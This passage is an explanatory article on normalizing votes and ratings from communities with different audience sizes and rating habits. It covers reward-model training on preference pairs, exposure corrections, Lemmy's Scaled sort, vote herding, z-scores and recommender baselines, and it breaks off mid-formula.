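# Normalizing Feedback from Communities with Different Rating Habits and Audience Sizes

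## What community ratings record and why raw totals mislead

Normalizing feedback means adjusting votes, ratings or other judgments from different groups so that they can sensibly be combined in one calculation. This is needed wherever people pool opinions, including on review sites, in international surveys, in forum rankings and, more recently, in AI development, where companies use human judgments to steer a language model toward answers people like. A community here is any group whose members rate under shared norms, such as the regulars of a forum, one country's survey respondents or a pool of paid annotators. Communities differ in how many people look at an item, how freely they approve and what they think deserves approval, and a plain sum mixes all of these differences together.

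### Votes, stars, sliders and pairs

Votes are the crudest and most plentiful signal. On Reddit, a site of many topic forums called subreddits, readers vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. The score leaves out readers who saw the comment but didn't vote. Star ratings, usually from one to five, also record degree, and sliders record it more finely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people rate replies from 21 language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that the raters never saw. They wanted to capture how strongly people preferred one reply to another, and they noted that ratings can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. They also acknowledged that using a slider takes more thought, which adds noise, and that slider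 scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

A preference pair records two responses to the same prompt and which one was preferred, but not their scores. Annotators produce pairs by choosing between two answers, and researchers can also build them from votes. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, sampled two answers with different net votes, and labelled the one with more votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs. *LLUMI* (2026), a project on supportive replies to people seeking mental health help, used 4,390 pairs. Some came from Reddit votes, and others paired well-liked human comments with a model's own drafts. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairs in practice and keeps ratings as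 supplementary data.

The pairs go into a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r, instead of more text. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores imply a 50 percent chance that people prefer A. A one-point lead for A implies 73 percent, and a two-point lead implies 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made, in practice by minimizing the average of −log P over all the pairs. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the same course that adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. In the next stage, the language model writes responses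 to a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model toward the kinds of response that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Quirks in a forum's votes can affect the models trained on them, and the choice of forum alone makes a visible difference. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested each version against real users' choices between chatbot replies. The version trained on Stack Exchange scored 62.8, the Quora version 60.2 and the Reddit version 55.1.

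### A model of one rating

For ratings on a scale, a simple measurement model covers most of what follows:

score = offset + spread × the community's valuation of the item + noise

In symbols, y_ci = a_c + b_c·v_ci + e_ci, where c is the community and i is the item. The valuation v_ci is how much the community values the item. The offset a_c is how high the community scores on average, regardless of the item; people usually call this leniency or harshness. The spread b_c is how far apart the community scores good and bad items. The offset and spread together make up the community's rating habit, which is how it turns an opinion into a number.

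Suppose a poor item has a valuation of −1, an ordinary one 0 and an excellent one +1. A lenient community with an offset of 4.2 stars and a spread of 0.4 rates these items 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6. A stricter one with an offset of 3.5 and a spread of 0.7 rates them 2.8, 3.5 and 4.2. A reader who sees only "4.2 stars" cannot know whether the item is excellent or ordinary.

Votes need a second formula, because a vote count depends on how many people had the chance to vote:

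expected votes = exposure × probability of approval

Exposure is the number of people who saw the item and could have rated it. If one in ten readers upvotes an answer, it collects about 1,000 upvotes from 10,000 readers and about 20 from 200. Rating habits change the probability that a reader upvotes, which is higher for every item in a forum where people upvote readily.

Two communities can therefore report different numbers for the same item for five reasons: exposure, offset, spread, norms and sampling noise.

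Exposure varies within a community as well as between communities. Comments posted early in a discussion get more views and so tend to score higher. Kawin Ethayarajh and his colleagues accounted for this when they compiled the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, a collection of 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits. They inferred that readers preferred comment A to comment B only if A was posted later and still scored higher. If the earlier comment scored higher, they drew no conclusion, because its extra views could explain the difference.

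An offset moves all of a community's scores up or down together, and a spread stretches or squeezes the gaps between them. As long as the spread is positive, neither can change how a community ranks its items, though the ends of the scale complicate this a little because ratings can't go above five stars. So when two communities rank the same items differently, differences in offset and spread cannot explain it.

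A norm is a community's standard for what deserves approval, and in the model it appears as a difference in valuations. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and tested whether software could tell comments in the top 5 percent of their own subreddit's scores from those in the bottom 70 percent. They found that what predicts approval in one type of community often counts against a comment in another. But training a separate copy of their best classifier for each community improved prediction only modestly. The classifier ranked a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one 73 percent of the time when trained on all 15 communities together, and an average of 74 percent of the time when trained separately, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each separate copy had only a fifteenth of the data, so the comparison probably understates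 how much local norms matter. Even so, much of what earns upvotes seems to be common to these communities.

Sampling noise comes from which readers happen to look and vote that day. If readers vote independently, the 20 upvotes expected from 200 readers will typically be off by about 4, or 20 percent, and the 1,000 expected from 10,000 readers by about 30, or 3 percent. But Reddit's scores are public, so readers there do not vote independently. According to the documentation for Stanford's dataset, a high score attracts further upvotes. A few lucky early votes can therefore inflate the final score, and a larger audience does not average that error away.

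Normalization is any transformation of scores meant to make them comparable across raters or communities. It should remove the effects of exposure, offset and spread but preserve norms, because a community's idea of a good answer is usually what people collected the feedback to learn. Once the scores are collected, no rescaling can remove sampling noise, and the most an analyst can do is give small samples less weight. A lenient community and one that truly likes everything more also produce identical scores, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

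### Three answers in two forums

Suppose someone asks a question and gets three answers. One cites its sources, one is funny and cites nothing, and one is plain. A large forum shows each answer to 10,000 readers, and a small forum shows each to 200. Readers can upvote as many answers as they like but can't downvote.

| Answer | Upvotes, large forum (10,000 readers) | Upvotes, small forum (200 readers) | Raw total |
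|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Funny, unsourced | 900 | 10 | 910 |
| Plain | 600 | 40 | 640 |

The funny answer wins on raw totals. The two forums ranked the answers in opposite orders, but the totals match the large forum's order and do not show that the small one disagreed, because the small forum supplied only 110 of the 1,910 votes. Its members could not have changed the winner. If all 200 of them had upvoted the plain answer and none the funny one, the plain answer would have reached 800 votes, and the funny one would still have had 900 from the large forum.

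Converting the totals to preference pairs does not help. The resulting pairs rank funny over plain, plain over sourced and funny over sourced, and the small forum's votes contradict all three. A reward model fitted to those pairs would score the joke above the citation, and a language model trained against it would shift toward jokes and away from citations.

The raw total depends partly on how many people each forum happened to show the answers to, and nobody chose those audiences as a fair sample. There is still a respectable case for using it. More people approved of the funny answer than of either alternative, so it wins if every reader's approval should count the same. Other rules are just as defensible, such as comparing vote rates or rescaling each forum's votes into z-scores. Applied to the same table, these rules can make either the sourced answer or the plain one the winner.

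### The same restaurants, films and museums

The clearest evidence on rating habits comes from cases where two groups rate the same things. Li and Hecht (2020), in *3 Stars on Yelp, 4 Stars on Google Maps*, matched 21,841 restaurants in seven US metropolitan areas across the two platforms, keeping only those with at least ten ratings on each. The restaurants averaged 4.2 stars on Google Maps, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 3.5 on Yelp, with a standard deviation of 0.7. (The worked numbers above use these figures for the lenient and strict communities.) Ninety-three percent of the restaurants had a higher average on Google Maps. A restaurant averaging four stars ranked above 72 percent of restaurants on Yelp but only 28 percent on Google Maps.

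The spread of ratings matters here as well as the offset. Chain restaurants trailed independent ones by a full star on Yelp but by only 0.4 of a star on Google Maps. If Google Maps users compressed Yelp's scale in the ratio of 0.4 to 0.7, a one-star gap would shrink to just under 0.6 of a star, so a narrower spread could account for most of the difference between the two gaps.

It could not explain why restaurants ranked differently on the two platforms. A fifth of the restaurants in the lower half on Google Maps were in the upper half on Yelp, and the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.74. The platforms' users have somewhat different tastes, averages of ten or so ratings are unreliable, or, probably, both. When Li and Hecht pooled the ratings by chain, the correlation across 90 brands rose to 0.94. This is consistent with noise causing much of the disagreement, but pooling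 also hides real differences of opinion about particular branches.

Raval (2023), in *Do Gatekeepers Develop Worse Products?*, found a similar pattern. Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, sorted more than 100,000 local businesses into quality tiers using consumer complaints and Better Business Bureau grades as well as the ratings themselves. Google ratings were about half a star higher than Yelp's for high-quality businesses and about a full star higher for low-quality ones, so subtracting one constant from every Google rating would not correct both ends of the range. Rating habits may not explain the whole difference. Among low-quality businesses, the reviews that filtering software marked as probably fake were much more favourable than the rest. A platform that catches fewer fakes will therefore seem to have a narrower spread of ratings, and it would be a mistake to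 treat that effect of fraud as a community's rating habit.

The measured offsets between language groups can be much smaller. Hale (2016), in *User Reviews and Language*, collected 516,641 TripAdvisor reviews of London attractions and, for each attraction, compared each language's average rating with the average from all other languages. Russian ratings were 0.29 stars higher and Portuguese ratings 0.17 higher, while Japanese ratings were 0.17 lower. German, Spanish and Italian ratings hardly differed from the rest. Rating habits may not fully explain even these differences. Hale notes that visitors who speak different languages can have different experiences at the same attraction, for instance if the information on offer varies by language.

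A group's rating offset may also differ from one kind of product to another. According to *Understanding the Impact of Culture in Assessing Helpfulness of Online Reviews* (2023), four and five stars made up more than 86 percent of English-language hotel ratings but only 67.6 percent of Arabic ones. For books the difference ran the other way, with five stars making up 38 percent of Arabic ratings and 30.9 percent of English ones. These figures compare whole collections of reviews, so the two groups may not have stayed in the same hotels or read the same books. Still, correcting Arabic book ratings for the harshness estimated from Arabic hotel ratings would have pushed them the wrong way.

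Film ratings are also hard to compare because people choose whether to rate at all. Koh, Hu and Clemons (2010), in *Do online reviews reflect a product's true perceived quality?*, compared US users of the film site IMDb with users of Douban, a similar site in China. For IMDb's 100 lowest-ranked films, US ratings clustered at the extremes, with one star the most common choice, while Douban's ratings of the same films formed a bell shape around the middle. On MovieLens, a recommendation service that gives its users a reason to rate everything they have watched, ratings of middling films had a single central peak, while IMDb's had spikes at both ends. A good part of the US pattern may therefore come from moderate viewers not rating, rather than from a difference in how widely the two communities spread their scores. In the measurement model, this kind of selection means the noise no longer averages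 out to zero.

Rating counts differ even more than star ratings. IMDb's top 100 films had about 2.9 million US ratings and 484,000 Douban ratings, a ratio of roughly six to one. For the bottom 100, the figures were 191,411 and 4,151, or about 46 to one. Koh and colleagues suggest that Chinese users are less inclined to post bad reviews, but they also allow that few people in China watched the bottom 100 films. The counts cannot show which explanation is right, because they leave out users of each site who saw a film but did not rate it.

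## Correcting for audience size and exposure

Since expected votes are exposure times the probability of approval, the obvious correction is to divide an item's votes by the number of people who saw it. For the three answers in the two forums, that gives these approval rates:

| Answer | Large forum | Small forum | Sum of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced | 3% | 30% | 33 |
| Funny, unsourced | 9% | 5% | 14 |
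| Plain | 6% | 20% | 26 |

The sourced answer now wins, and the funny one, which won on raw totals, comes last. The winner changes because the last column adds the two forums' rates with equal weight, so the 200 readers of one forum count as much as the 10,000 of the other. If an analyst instead divides each raw total by all 10,200 readers, the funny answer still leads with 8.9 percent.

Correcting for exposure gives the small forum's votes more influence than the large forum's. Members of the small forum upvote more freely, and the gap between their favourite and least favourite answers is 25 points, against 6 in the large forum. As a result, the final order matches the small forum's order exactly.

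### Counting the viewers

Calculating these rates requires knowing how many people saw the answers, here 10,000 and 200. Outsiders seldom have that figure and may be tempted to use membership instead. If the small forum has 2,000 members and the figure for the large forum is right, dividing by members cuts the small forum's rates to 3, 0.5 and 2 percent. The sums become 6 for the sourced answer, 9.5 for the funny one and 8 for the plain one, so the funny answer ranks first again. A wrong denominator doesn't change the order within a forum, since it scales all of that forum's rates equally, but it changes how much the forum contributes to the sum.

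A community's member count is a poor guide to its readership. In September 2025, Reddit replaced the member count displayed for each subreddit with weekly visitors and weekly contributions. The company explained that subscriber numbers often reflected a subreddit's age rather than its current activity (quoted in Tubefilter, 2025). The count can be too high or too low because it includes people who joined years ago and no longer read, and omits people who read and vote without joining. Reddit also said that most communities let non-members post and comment (quoted in Social Media Today).

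Weekly visitors are a better measure, but they describe a whole community rather than one post. According to Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, AskReddit had about 15.5 million weekly visitors in November 2025 and the news subreddit had 4.7 million, but not all of those visitors saw every post. Reddit gave no view counts for individual posts when the programmer Todd Schneider studied its front page. *The reddit Front Page is Not a Meritocracy* (Schneider, 2014) therefore uses page views from Imgur, an image host that published them. Imgur accounted for 43 percent of the posts that reached Reddit's top 100, and the median Imgur post that reached first place had more than two million views.

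Even a page view may not mean that anyone read the item. A commenter on *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* suggests using each reader's screen size and how far they scrolled to estimate which items they reached, then calculating upvotes per reader. A site's operator could do this, but a researcher with only a download of the votes could not.

### Few votes and the Wilson bound

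Approval rates are also unreliable when few people have voted. An item with one viewer and one upvote has a rate of 100 percent. A common remedy is to rank items by the lowest approval rate that could plausibly have produced the votes. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommended this to web programmers, using a formula called the Wilson lower bound:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

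Here n is the number of people who voted, p is the share of them who approved, and z sets how cautious the score is. A z of 1.96 gives the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval. One approval from one voter then scores 21 percent, while 90 approvals from 100 voters score 83 percent.

Miller argued against ranking items by upvotes minus downvotes. In his example, one item has 600 positive and 400 negative ratings, and another has 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative. The second has the higher net score, 1,000 against 200, although only 55 percent of its ratings are positive, compared with 60 percent for the first. The Wilson lower bound is 56.9 percent for the first item and 54.0 percent for the second, so it correctly ranks the first item higher.

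On sites with downvotes, the share of votes that are positive corrects for exposure without a count of viewers. But it describes only the people who voted. If readers who dislike a post mostly scroll past it, the share will be high everywhere. On a forum without downvotes, this share can't be calculated, so n has to be the number of viewers.

The bound also makes scores depend on audience size again. A 30 percent approval rate scores 24.1 percent if it comes from 200 readers and 29.1 percent if it comes from 10,000. This caution is sensible when a site wants to keep flukes off the top of a list, but when the aim is to combine communities, it marks down every item from the small ones, including items that deserved their rate. In the example with three answers, the penalty is too small to matter, and the summed bounds are 26.8 for sourced, 20.6 for plain and 11.2 for funny. Miller returned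 to the problem in *Bayesian Average Ratings* (2012) with a method he considered more flexible. Shrinkage, a related approach, pulls uncertain estimates toward the average, so it can raise or lower them.

### Logarithms and Lemmy's Scaled sort

Taking logarithms turns the vote formula into a sum:

log(expected votes) = log(exposure) + log(probability of approval)

Taking logs turns audience size into a constant that raises all of a forum's items by the same amount. If both forums vote on the same items, and each shows all of them to the same number of people, this constant doesn't affect the order and doesn't need to be known. Adding the base-10 logs of the votes in the two forums gives 4.26 for the sourced answer, 3.95 for the funny one and 4.38 for the plain one, so this time the plain answer wins. Adding logs is equivalent to multiplying the votes (300 × 60, 900 × 10 and 600 × 40), which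 favors answers that do fairly well in both forums. The method fails if an item has no votes in one forum, because zero has no logarithm, so programmers usually add a small number to the votes first.

When a site ranks posts from many communities on one page, each community votes on different posts, so the constant no longer cancels. Reddit's "hot" ranking takes the log of net upvotes and also favours newer posts. mitodl's *Sorting*, developers' notes from an MIT project that used Reddit's code, explains that a post needs ten times as many net upvotes to stay above a post 12.5 hours newer. The logarithm reduces the advantage of a larger audience, but by the same arithmetic, posts in a community with 50 times the audience still get a head start of about 21 hours.

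Lemmy, free forum software with a structure much like Reddit's, has a sort called Scaled that tries to remove the rest. Lemmy's *Ranking Algorithm*, a page of its documentation, gives the formula, which comes to this without a constant multiplier and a floor for heavily downvoted posts:

Rank = log(3 + score) / (hours since posting + 2)^1.8

Scaled rank = Rank / log(2 + monthly active users)

The score is upvotes minus downvotes. According to the documentation, the first logarithm is there because votes tend to snowball, so the first ten should matter as much as the next hundred. An active user is someone who posted, commented or voted in the community during the past month. Lemmy originally didn't count people who only voted, and it still doesn't count people who only read.

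If two posts are the same age, the time term cancels. A post with 997 points in a community of 99,998 active users gets log(1,000) / log(100,000), or 3/5 = 0.6. A post with 7 points in a community of 98 gets log(10) / log(100), or 1/2 = 0.5. The larger community's post ranks higher, but the smaller community's post would overtake it with a total of 13 points.

Scaled corrects for community size much less than dividing by the number of users would. The 997 points equal 1 percent of the large community's active users, and the 7 points equal 7 percent of the small one's, so a per-user rule would have ranked the small community's post well ahead. Under Scaled, that post needs points equal to 13 percent of its community's active users to win. Dividing the log of the score by the log of the community's size gives the power to which the size must be raised to equal the score. At a scaled rank of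 0.6, a post in a community 1,000 times as large therefore needs about 63 times as many points, whereas a per-user rule would require 1,000 times as many.

The same formula ranks posts from the smallest communities far too high. A new post starts with one point. In a community with eight active users, that gives it log(4) / log(10), or 0.602, which is enough to outrank the post with 997 points at the same age.

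Lemmy (2023) announced Scaled in the release notes for version 0.19 that December, but by then the code no longer matched the documented formula. The old version could give a heavily downvoted post a rank of zero, and the software skipped such posts when it recalculated ranks, so they would have stayed at the bottom for good. To fix this, Lemmy (2023) had changed log(3 + score) to log(2 + score) in October and kept the number inside the log from falling below 2. With the new version, the small community's post needs 14 points instead of 13.

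Users complained that the result looked like a list of the newest posts. One user, .Donuts, found the "Hot" sort too similar to "New", switched to Scaled on other people's advice, and found it even worse, with a run of new posts that had one upvote or none. Under the revised code, a brand-new post with one point in the community of 98 does outrank the 997-point post from the large community once that post is about 80 minutes old. This happens because the logarithms reduce a thousandfold difference in votes to a factor of about six, while the time term, which is not compressed in this way, cuts a post's rank by a factor of 25 in its first ten hours.

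The developers had foreseen part of this, noting in the original code, Lemmy's *Adding a scaled sort, to boost smaller communities*, that they might need to make the log curve "less pronounced". Lemmy's *Use different counts for denominator in scaled rank for posts*, which was in the code by early February 2025, later replaced monthly active users in the log with the number of comments and votes on the community's posts from the past month. A community of 98 people who comment and vote 998 times now has a divisor of 3 instead of 2. This partly corrects for voting habits as well as size, since a community that votes more has a higher count. It doesn't help much with dormant communities, where a lone new post still gets almost the smallest possible divisor, and it doesn't change the time term. The replies to .Donuts quoted code that already contained the new divisor, though his server may not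 have been running it yet.

### Comparing posts with others from the same community

Another option when view counts are missing is to compare each item with the rest of its community's output. The simplest version is a percentile, the share of the community's other items that an item beats. It requires only the votes and enough other items for comparison. Goyal and colleagues used this idea to label the top 5 percent of comments in each subreddit. Because a percentile depends only on order, it removes the effects of a community's audience size, offset and spread, provided the items had similar exposure.

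Converting votes to percentiles also discards useful information. The best post in a forum full of poor ones gets the same percentile as the best post in an excellent forum, and a narrow win gets the same percentile as a landslide. In a quiet community where most posts have one or two votes, one extra vote can move a post up by dozens of percentile points. In the example with two forums, percentiles produce a three-way tie. If the answers ranked first, second and third in each forum get 100, 50 and 0, all three total 100, because the forums rank them in opposite orders and now have equal weight.

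Reddit's front page once used a correction of this general kind. According to mitodl's notes, it sorted posts by a "normalized" version of the hot score so that busy communities did not crowd out quiet ones. Schneider recorded the top 100 posts every five minutes for about six weeks in 2014, collecting some 15,000 posts. Nearly all the posts that reached the top 100 with low scores, under about 200, came from outside the 15 or so most popular subreddits. Yet hardly any post from any subreddit reached the top 25 with fewer than 1,000 points. Some subreddits, such as the one on personal finance, often appeared near the bottom of the second page but almost never on the first. Schneider guessed that Reddit wanted more variety than votes alone would produce, since cute animal pictures collect votes so easily. If so, the correction was partly an editorial choice about what people should see, and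 researchers would be wrong to treat front-page exposure as a neutral result of voting.

The same method can compare one community with its own past. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives posts a score called karma, and average karma rose for years as the site grew. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, an analysis from April 2021, divided each post's karma by the average for the month in which it appeared. A post with 60 karma from a month averaging 20 would get 3, the same as a post with 150 from a month averaging 50. The Forum now has a sorting option that makes a similar adjustment.

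Dividing a post's votes by the average for its period corrects for readership only if the post collects its votes soon after publication. A commenter on the analysis pointed out that a post from 2015 ranked suspiciously high, probably because newer posts kept linking to it. Such a post gets votes from today's larger audience, but the analysis divides its total by an average from when the audience was smaller.

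The monthly average reflects vote weights and the number of posts as well as audience size. Users with more karma cast heavier votes on this forum, and *Revisiting the karma system* complains that this inflates recent scores. Its author could cast a strong vote worth 5 points after writing fewer than a dozen posts. The 2021 analysis found that average karma had levelled off in the previous two years or so, and suggested that this was partly because people published more than three times as many posts in 2020 as in 2018. If the extra posts were weaker, they lowered the average and made every other post from those months look better. *Sort forum posts by* proposes weighting karma by the forum's monthly activity instead. That would avoid comparing posts with others from the same month, but activity only approximates readership, much as it does on Lemmy.

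### Comparing only within one thread

Two comments under the same question share a community, a topic and, roughly, an audience. Comparing only such comments removes differences in traffic between forums and between threads, and it produces preference pairs directly. Ethayarajh and his colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset this way. According to Stanford's documentation, a Reddit score means little by itself because busier subreddits and posts have more high-scoring comments.

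Early comments still have a head start, so the dataset requires the later comment to have scored higher. The documentation contradicts itself on this rule. The introduction explains it correctly, but the numbered selection rule reverses the order, requiring the preferred comment to have been written no later than the other. The data fields match the introduction. One field records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and its value is never negative. In a sample record about taking raspberries apart, the preferred comment has 340 points, and the other, posted two seconds earlier, has 166.

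The compilers also required the post to have at least 10 points and each comment at least 2. They took at most 50 comments from any post, which still allows up to 1,225 pairs per post.

The later-comment rule throws away many pairs in which the earlier comment won because it was better. Even in the pairs it keeps, the later comment may have had more views. Suppose someone asks a question at night, two people answer within the hour, and most readers arrive in the morning. Nearly all of them find both answers there, and whichever is on top gets more views, regardless of which came first.

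Small counts are a problem here too. According to the documentation, training may work better on pairs with a larger ratio between the two scores, such as those where one comment has at least twice the score of the other. The ratio helps correct for audience size, because a bigger audience multiplies both scores and leaves the ratio roughly unchanged. But a comment with 4 points against one with 2 has the same ratio as 400 against 200. Since every comment starts at 1, the first case is three net upvotes against one, and a couple of voters could reverse that order.

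Comparing within threads keeps large communities from dominating through higher scores, but they can still dominate by supplying more pairs. The engineering subreddit contributes 62,888 pairs to the Stanford dataset, while the social science subreddit contributes 3,041. If a reward model is trained on the whole dataset with every pair weighted equally, the engineering subreddit will have about 20 times as much weight in training as the social science one.

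### Votes that follow votes

On most sites, an item's exposure depends on its votes, because a high score earns a better position and so more views, but all of these corrections treat exposure as independent of votes. Readers can also see the score and may be swayed by it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this influence in *Social influence bias* (2013), using a randomized experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no added vote. Because the assignment was random, differences in quality could not explain later differences in ratings between the groups.

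When Muchnik and colleagues gave a comment an artificial upvote, the next person to see it was 32 percent more likely to upvote it. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended up with ratings 25 percent higher on average. Artificial downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but upvotes from other readers more than offset them. The researchers attribute the herding partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting, on a site where people already tended to upvote.

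Dividing by viewers cannot remove this effect, since the extra approval is real and came from people who saw the comment, and neither can comparing within a thread. If two equally good comments would each have reached 40 points and one gets a lucky early vote, it may finish with 50, and the pair goes into the training data as a preference. The Stanford documentation warns that its labels may differ from what independent votes would have shown, and that models trained on them may not carry over to settings where people vote without seeing a score. Keeping only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2 should help, because the average boost in the experiment was much smaller than that, though the average gives little information about the boost to the luckiest comments.

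The size of the effect also varies by subject, which makes it hard to correct across communities. MIT News reported that comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed positive herding, while those on economics, information technology, general news and "fun" did not. A large lead in a politics forum may therefore be worth less than the same lead in a programming forum. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence and was not involved in the research, wondered whether the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes was limited to sites with a generally positive mood.

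Watts had earlier worked with Matthew Salganik on an artificial music market in which only some listeners could see what others had chosen. They used a song's success among listeners who could not see others' choices as a measure of its quality. Haldar reports in *The difference between a herd and a crowd* that when popularity was visible, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. If votes on comments work similarly, they separate excellent comments from terrible ones well but rank those in between much less reliably.

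The most direct remedy is to show items to people at random for a while, ideally with the scores hidden, so neither earlier votes nor position influence the result. In *Randomize HN*, Luu proposed randomizing which submissions get attention on Hacker News, a technology forum where the first few voters can determine whether a post succeeds. When the site tried this, many poor submissions briefly reached the front page and then vanished, and the moderators judged that it did not work very well. They now choose promising submissions by hand and give them a second chance at the front page, so a post's exposure depends partly on whether a moderator liked it.

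## Correcting for lenient, harsh and extreme raters

Approval rates put the two forums' votes in the same unit, but they still reflect each forum's rating habits. The small forum's approval rates for the three answers average 18.3 percent and the large forum's average 6 percent, and the small forum's rates are also much more spread out. Star ratings and slider scores have the same problem. The usual remedy is local normalization, which rescales the scores from each rater or community using only those scores.

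### Mean-centering, z-scores, min-max scaling and ranks

Mean-centering subtracts a community's average from each of its scores:

centered score = y_ci − ȳ_c

Here y_ci is the score that community c gave item i, and ȳ_c is the average of all its scores. Under the measurement model, subtracting ȳ_c from y_ci leaves b_c(v_ci − v̄_c) plus noise. This removes the offset a_c, but also v̄_c, the community's average valuation of the items it rated. Centering therefore assumes that all the communities valued their items equally on average. If one community saw better items, or truly likes everything more, centering removes that difference. It doesn't change the spread b_c, so a community that uses more of the scale still has more influence on a total.

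A z-score also divides by the community's standard deviation, s_c, which measures how far its scores typically lie from their average:

z = (y_ci − ȳ_c) / s_c

This removes differences in spread as well as offset. In the earlier example, the lenient community's ratings of 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6 and the strict community's 2.8, 3.5 and 4.2 both become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. *Trust your neighbors* (2021), a survey of recommendation methods, explains the reasoning with two users who both average 3 stars. A 5 from the user whose ratings vary less is more exceptional, so it should count as stronger praise. But z-scores also remove any real difference in how strongly communities feel, so they are fair only if each community saw about the same differences in value between the items.

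Min-max scaling sets a community's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1:

scaled score = (y_ci − lowest_c) / (highest_c − lowest_c)

Min-max scaling corrects much the same rating habits as a z-score and loses much the same information, but it depends entirely on the community's lowest-rated and highest-rated items. Scores of 40, 50 and 60 become 0, 0.5 and 1. If the community also rates one terrible item 0, they become 0.67, 0.83 and 1, and the gaps between them shrink by two thirds. Communities that rate more items tend to have more extreme highs and lows, so their ordinary items end up closer together. Some analysts instead use the ends of the scale, such as one and five stars, as the lowest and highest values, but this only changes the units and doesn't correct for rating habits.

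Ranks keep nothing but the order. They are the percentiles described earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1:

rank score = number of the community's items scored lower / (number of items − 1)

Tied items share the average of their positions. Ranks remove differences in offset and spread, along with any other distortion that preserves order, such as a habit of spreading poor items widely but squeezing good ones together near the top. The other three methods cannot correct that habit because they only shift and stretch the scale. Like any percentile, a rank doesn't show how much better one item scored than another. Using ranks also assumes that each community rated a comparable set of items.

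### Why the plain answer now wins

Applied to the approval rates and added across the two forums, the four methods give these totals:

| Answer | Mean-centered | Z-scores | Min-max | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced | +8.7 | −0.09 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Funny, unsourced | −10.3 | −0.07 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Plain | +1.7 | +0.16 | 1.1 | 1 |

Mean-centering leaves the sourced answer in first place, where it was when the rates were added. Both forums rated all three answers, so subtracting each forum's average lowers every answer's total by the same 24.3 points and can't change the order. Centering changes a ranking only when communities rate different items or rate them in different proportions.

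Z-scores do change the winner, because they remove the wider spread that had let the small forum decide the total almost alone. After standardization, the large forum's scores for the sourced, funny and plain answers are −1.22, +1.22 and 0, and the small forum's are +1.14, −1.30 and +0.16. The forums' scores for the sourced and funny answers have opposite signs and similar sizes, so they nearly cancel. The plain answer wins because it is exactly halfway between the other two in the large forum and slightly above halfway in the small one. It also wins under min-max scaling, for the same reason. Ranks give the same three-way tie as percentiles did.

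This is a fragile way to choose a winner, because chance alone typically moves a count like the plain answer's 40 upvotes in the small forum by five or six votes. With 35, the plain answer would have been exactly halfway between the other two there too, and all three would have tied under z-scores and min-max scaling. With 34, it would have come last.

The result also depends on which items are used to compute the average and standard deviation. Three answers are far too few, so an analyst would normally use each forum's whole history. If the small forum's approval rates had a standard deviation of 20 points across all its past answers, instead of the 10.3 among these three, and the other averages and standard deviations stayed the same, its z-scores would shrink by about half. The large forum would then dominate, and the funny answer would win with +0.56.

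### From GroupLens to the Netflix Prize

Designers of recommender systems met this problem early, because they predict one person's rating from other people's. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, described a system for Usenet, a network of discussion boards, in which readers rated articles from 1 to 5. GroupLens used mean-centered ratings to predict how much a reader, a, would like an article, i:

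prediction = r̄_a + Σ w_u(r_ui − r̄_u) / Σ w_u

Each r_ui is another reader's rating of the article, r̄_u is that reader's average, and the weight w_u is larger for people who agreed with reader a in the past. The final step adds back reader a's own average, r̄_a. Resnick and colleagues give the example of two people whose ratings are perfectly correlated, although one gives scores from 3 to 5 and the other from 1 to 3. If the generous reader gives an article a 5, the system predicts a 3 for the harsh reader. The system also kept separate ratings for each discussion board, since two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes.

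Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002), in *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, measured how much the correction helps. They extended a comparison from 1999, with consistent findings. They took 100,000 film ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, withheld ten ratings from each test user, and calculated how far the predictions were from the withheld ratings on average. These were the errors for simple predictions that ignored similarities in taste:

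| Method | Average error, in stars |
|---|---|
| Average of the raw ratings | 0.835 |
| Average of z-scores | 0.790 |
| Average of mean-centered ratings | 0.784 |

Mean-centering cut the error by 6 percent, and z-scores did slightly worse. Among 404 variants of the personalized method, z-scores did slightly better than mean-centering, but the difference was not significant, and Herlocker and colleagues recommended mean-centering. When they used ranks instead of ratings to measure how similar two users were, predictions stayed the same or got slightly worse. They attributed this to ties, since a five-point scale allows only five distinct ranks.

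Part of the gain from centering comes from adding back the user's own average, which helps predict the rating a generous or harsh user will give. Someone who pools ratings to rank films skips that step, so these figures probably overstate how much centering improves the ranking.

Mean-centering also misjudges a user who has only rated good films. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, used a baseline that takes the films into account. It was part of the winning entry in a contest to improve Netflix's predictions, based on more than 100 million ratings:

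predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i

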